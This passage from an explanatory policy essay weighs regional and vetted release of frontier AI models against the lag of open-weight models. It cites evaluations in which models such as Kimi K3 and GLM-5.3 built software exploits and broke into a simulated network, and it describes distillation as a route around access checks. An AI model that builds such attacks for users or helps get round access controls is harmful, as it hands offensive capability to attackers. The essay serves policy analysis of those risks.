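Vetted release denies the model to almost everyone else, including all the harmless users in permitted countries. A company that needs revenue would struggle to sustain that. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally about two weeks later, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026). Vetted release may suit a model's first weeks, or a few models with unusually dangerous abilities, but it doesn't suit a service for hundreds of millions of people.

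### How much time a limit buys

Even a perfect regional limit on access to Claude or ChatGPT can't stop anyone from using an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for download. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
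| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The figures come from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The two sources use different tests, so their figures don't show clearly whether the gap is shrinking.

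A model four months behind is probably good enough for the student, so a regional limit is less of a hardship but also achieves less. The gap matters more to an attacker. The July 2026 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, compared Moonshot's new model with the best American ones. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, the best American models built attacks that could take control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 built none. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

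One success in ten is still worrying because an attacker can try again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it or ban anyone from using it. The network was an easy target, with nobody defending it, but Epoch AI has since found a more practical danger. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

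Against attackers, then, a limit mostly causes delay. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview in April 2026 to companies that run critical infrastructure so that they could find and fix their own flaws. A six-month delay is useful if hospitals and banks use it to fix their systems, but many won't. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

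Distillation can shorten that time for everyone. American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights that July. When a company distils a frontier model and publishes the result, the student and the attacker can benefit from the copied answers without getting past any check. In the earlier example, if the developer pays $1 million for its ten million answers and publishes the resulting model, the attacker no longer has to spend $100.
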